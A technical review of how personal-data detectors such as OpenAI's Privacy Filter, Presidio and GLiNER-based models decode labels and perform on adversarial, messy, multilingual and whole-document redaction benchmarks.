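Picking the most likely label for each token separately can produce an illegal sequence, such as a B followed by an O. Viterbi decoding finds the highest-scoring legal sequence. After B or I, the next label must be I or E of the same category. After O, E or S, the next label must be O, B or S.

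1. For the first token, keep the score of every label that can start a text.
2. For each later token and each possible label, keep only the best legal path that ends in that label.
3. After the last token, take the best path that doesn't stop in the middle of an item, and trace it back to the start.

If $z_i(y)$ is the model's score for label $y$ at token $i$, the best path ending in $y$ has the score

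$$\delta_i(y) = z_i(y) + \max_{y' \to y \text{ legal}} \big[\delta_{i-1}(y') + b(y', y)\big].$$

The term $b$ is an adjustable bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next. Step 2 keeps only the best path for each label, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Suppose the model gives "Maria" probabilities of 0.6 for B, 0.3 for S and 0.1 for O, and gives "Lopez" 0.5 for O, 0.4 for E and 0.1 for S. With $b$ set to zero, the score of a path corresponds to the product of its probabilities:

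| Labels for "Maria Lopez" | Product | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| B, O | 0.30 | no |
| B, E | 0.24 | yes |
| S, O | 0.15 | yes |
| O, O | 0.05 | yes |

The decoder chooses B, E and masks the whole name, whereas choosing each label separately would have left "Lopez" visible. But the decoder can still choose a legal sequence that is wrong. If the probabilities for "Lopez" were 0.7 for O and 0.2 for E, then the sequence S, O would score 0.21 against 0.12 for B, E, and the decoder would leave the surname visible.

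Privacy Filter has six settings for these bonuses and penalties. Without retraining the model, users can adjust them so that it starts and continues items more readily, which raises recall but also causes more false alarms.

### OpenAI's adversarial tests

De Bourcy and colleagues had GPT models write two kinds of difficult text. In the misleading-category test, a sentence presents personal data as something else, such as an email address as the title of a painting, while the context still suggests what the data really is. In the other tests, personal data appears in unusual formats. OpenAI did not train the detector on data generated this way.

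| Test | Examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading category | 178 | 73% | 69% |
| Irregular spacing | 270 | 70% | 63% |
| Look-alike characters | 247 | 82% | 91% |
| Line breaks | 219 | 45% | 81% |
| Digits as words | 156 | 72% | 67% |
| Phonetic alphabet | 115 | 27% | 69% |
| Separators replaced | 85 | 56% | 98% |
| Word replaced by an emoji | 46 | 95% | 96% |
| Symbol replaced by an emoji | 31 | 91% | 94% |
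| Very short names | 24 | 89% | 96% |

The model card gives no scores for the same sentences without the tricks, so the table doesn't show how much each trick lowered them. The closest comparison is a separate test on simple English sentences, where recall was 86% when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the item, 71% when it came after, and 58% with no such clue. Elsewhere, the card gives 96% for what appear to be the same 1,181 sentences with the clue first. The 69% recall under a misleading category is therefore within the range for ordinary text.

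The formats also apply to different kinds of data, which probably explains some of the difference between rows. Replaced separators affect email and web addresses, and Privacy Filter found at least 96% of plain email addresses even with no clue. Spelled-out digits affect phone and account numbers, and it found only 32% of plain phone numbers with no clue.

Two kinds of error explain the two lowest precision figures. Several code words in the phonetic alphabet, such as "Charlie" and "Oscar", are also first names, so the model labels them as people. When a line break splits a web address, the model may label a name inside it as a person instead of labelling the whole address. In both cases, the mislabelled words are part of something the detector should hide anyway, so the more serious problem for redaction is whatever it leaves visible around them.

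### Messy text without an attacker

Much of the text a detector receives is messy, even though nobody is trying to fool it. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) built a clean set of 100 examples and a stress set of 560, with 80 examples of each of seven kinds: run-on text, casual conversation, ambiguous names, abbreviations, mixed data types, typos, and switches between languages. A program filled hand-written templates with invented names and numbers, so the correct labels were known in advance.

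Zafar and Nowaczyk compared three detectors developed by others: spaCy's large English model, which is a compact neural tagger; Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector; and Qwen2.5-3B, a prompted language model. Presidio finds numbers and emails with pattern rules and, in this test, used spaCy to find names. Where a table cell has two figures, the first is for the clean set and the second is for the stress set.

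| | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data types scored | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| F1 | 76 → 69% | 82 → 76% | 92 → 85% |
| Recall, all types | 85 → 71% | 89 → 78% | 92 → 79% |
| Recall, people | 97 → 95% | 97 → 95% | 73 → 78% |
| Recall, locations | 73 → 46% | 73 → 46% | 94 → 47% |
| Recall, card numbers | – | 90 → 70% | 100 → 54% |
| F1 on typos | – → 52% | – → 66% | – → 87% |

The overall scores don't rank the systems fairly, because each system is scored only on the types it supports. Precision hardly changed, but the share of missed items doubled for spaCy and Presidio and rose about 2.6-fold for Qwen.

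The systems failed in different ways. SpaCy missed unfamiliar invented towns, and in text without punctuation it sometimes ran a name together with the words after it. Presidio missed emails and phone numbers that didn't fit its patterns and labelled stray numbers as dates, so only 49% of the birth dates it labelled on the stress set were correct. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers and labelled towns as part of a longer address. It also returned unreadable output for 14 of the 560 texts.

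Zafar and Nowaczyk treat Qwen's 21% miss rate as the share of personal data left exposed. This overstates the risk, because an item counted as found only if Qwen also labelled its type correctly. A tool that masks every type would still hide a card number labelled as a social security number, or a town labelled as part of an address. The 14 unreadable outputs are worse than the same number of ordinary misses, because each one exposes all the personal data in its text.

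They suggest running all three kinds of system together, so that each can catch what the others miss. That would help with emails and card numbers, but less with invented towns, which all three tended to miss. It would also produce more false alarms, since each system would add its own.

### Privacy Filter outside its training domain

*Mind the Gap* didn't include Privacy Filter. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the model on 32 datasets in 14 languages without further training. These tests measure performance under domain shift, where the text differs from the training data, and involve no attack. The table shows some of the English or mixed-language results, where a detection counts as correct only if its boundaries match exactly.

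| Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic personal data (AI4Privacy) | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| Customer support | 46% | 84% | 60% |
| Medical consultations (SPY) | 32% | 82% | 46% |
| Financial documents | 64% | 49% | 55% |
| News (CoNLL-2003) | 61% | 53% | 57% |
| People in MultiCoNER | 68% | 28% | 40% |

The detector had a higher F1 score on the financial documents than on the medical consultations, even though it missed half of the personal data in the financial documents and less than a fifth in the medical ones. The medical result is clearly better for someone whose data is in the text.

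The first row is also lower than OpenAI's published scores. OpenAI reports an F1 of 96% on AI4Privacy data when counting single tokens. For whole items, it reports 93%, after excluding some categories and correcting some labels.

On people's names in MultiCoNER, F1 averaged 21% for languages written in the Latin alphabet but was 4% for Farsi and 3% for Ukrainian. Uppala argues that the dataset's labels match the detector's because the test covers only people. But OpenAI trained the detector to find private people, and many names in MultiCoNER's Wikipedia sentences belong to public figures. This difference could explain low scores in general, but probably not the gap between English (40%) and Ukrainian (3%). In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, F1 was 88% for Arabic and 90% for Russian, so the weakness depends heavily on the kind of text.

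Uppala found that XLM-R, an older multilingual encoder, overtook Privacy Filter after fine-tuning on about 500 synthetic English examples. The comparison favours XLM-R because its predictions counted as correct if they overlapped the right item at all, while Privacy Filter's needed exact boundaries.

### GLiNER-based rivals

Privacy Filter's categories are fixed unless someone retrains it. Detectors based on GLiNER instead take category names as part of their input and look for stretches of text that fit each one. A company can add "employee number" without new training, although the model may not recognise employee numbers well.

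Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, tested their own detector on 200 documents from SPY, a collection of legal questions and medical consultations. Its average F1 was 47%, against 37% for Privacy Filter and 37% to 39% for three other GLiNER models. Privacy Filter came closer in recall, finding 64% of the items of personal data in the legal texts and 67% in the medical ones, against 72% and 68% for GLiNER2-PII. The other GLiNER models found no more than 43% in either.

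The SPY benchmark labels only the personal data of the person who wrote the text. Correctly masking a doctor's phone number therefore counts as a false positive, which is why *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports only recall on SPY. De Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training data and raised its token-level F1 from 55% to 96%. Much of that gain must have come from learning what SPY counts as personal data.

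Other benchmarks have similar problems. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) used a language model to relabel AI4Privacy under stricter rules. In five categories, including passport and card numbers, 59% to 86% of all positive examples had the label only in the original data. Often the sentence contained a string of characters but no context to identify it. Hsu and Berlin work at Cisco and were also testing their own detector. Before comparing recall, they set every model to the same false-alarm rate on real chatbot conversations, so that no model could score higher just by masking more text.

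Privacy Filter beat GLiNER on two benchmarks with broader definitions of personal data. In *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 25 languages and 51 data types, Privacy Filter scored an F1 of 51% and GLiNER 32% when any overlap with the right type counted as correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to extract the data, reached 64%. When the boundaries had to match exactly, Privacy Filter dropped to 17% and GLiNER only to 29%. Part of Privacy Filter's drop occurs because REDACT labels a full name and also the first name and surname inside it. Privacy Filter gives each token one label, so it cannot mark all three.

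*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan et al., 2026) scored 35 models by the characters they masked in 200 documents. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1, the best GLiNER model scored 0.47, and large language models with tools averaged 0.71. When 85 volunteers did the same task, they agreed with the benchmark on 89% of the items that must always be hidden but only 48% of those that depend on context, so the second group may not have a single correct set of labels.

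### One missed name in a whole document

In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested detectors on whole synthetic documents, such as contracts and medical summaries. The British documents contain about 26 items of personal data each, so small miss rates add up, as they do in a sentence with several entities. If errors were independent, a detector that found 99% of items would still miss at least one in about 23% of the documents. Keeping that share to 2% would require a recall of about 99.92%.

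The table shows results for 1,000 British documents, some of which contain noise such as typos and unusual number formats. A document counts as leaked if at least one whole item is still visible.

| Detector | Identifiers found | Names, addresses, organisations found | Documents that leak | Without noise / with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | 95.7% | 84.4% | 81.1% | 81.6% / 80.5% |
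| Presidio | 92.5% | 58.5% | 61.1% | 40.9% / 89.0% |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 95.4% | 88.9% | 58.3% | 38.3% / 86.0% |
| pii-roundtrip | 100% | 99.98% | 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.5% |

Privacy Filter found far more names and addresses than Presidio but leaked personal data in more documents. It has no category for organisations, and its leak rate fell to 33% when Beskorovainyi excluded them from the count. The missing category probably also explains why noise seems not to affect the leak rate. If most documents already leak an organisation, the extra errors caused by noise hardly change the number of documents with leaks.

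Beskorovainyi built pii-roundtrip, the last detector in the table, on top of GLiNER Guard and developed it on documents from the same generator, so its lead would probably be smaller on real documents. But one of its methods, masking every mention of a name once it has found one, should help any detector. If a letter names someone five times and a detector finds each mention independently with probability 0.95, it hides all five only 77% of the time. If finding one mention is enough to mask the rest, the person is exposed only if the detector misses all five, which almost never happens. Recall per mention is the same in both cases, so an average over mentions would not show the difference in protection.

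Results on real documents were no better. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested detectors on 1,067 American police reports. California law requires prosecutors to first read such reports without names or mentions of race. Privacy Filter left at least one name in 66.6% of the reports, and Presidio did so in 71.3%. The researchers' own system, bc2, which prompts GPT-4.1, did so in 2.1%. They acknowledge that bc2's figure may be too low because they had improved the system using errors from the same reports. They used a language model to check the redacted texts and corrected for its errors using a sample labelled by people.

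On the scanned pages of LeakageBench, every system left critical data exposed on at least 96.8% of pages. But Vijaya Kumar and colleagues counted an item as hidden only if the detector's box closely matched the correct one and had the right type. A box that was slightly too small or too large could count as a leak, so the figure is a poor measure of how much a person could still read.

A test that measures leak rates also needs to limit false alarms, because a detector that masks the whole text never leaks. In a police report, "black" may describe a suspect or a car, and a prosecutor may need to know the car's colour. Hsu and Berlin's method of fixing the false-alarm rate first would also work for whole documents.

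OpenAI's difficult formats, the templates in *Mind the Gap* and Beskorovainyi's noise are all fixed in advance, so none of these evaluations searches for the worst case against each detector. They are a poor measure of the risk from someone who can keep changing a text until it gets past a company's filter. A search like the boundary attack on NER models would give a better estimate of that risk if it counted an attack as successful only when real personal data stayed visible, not whenever a label changed.
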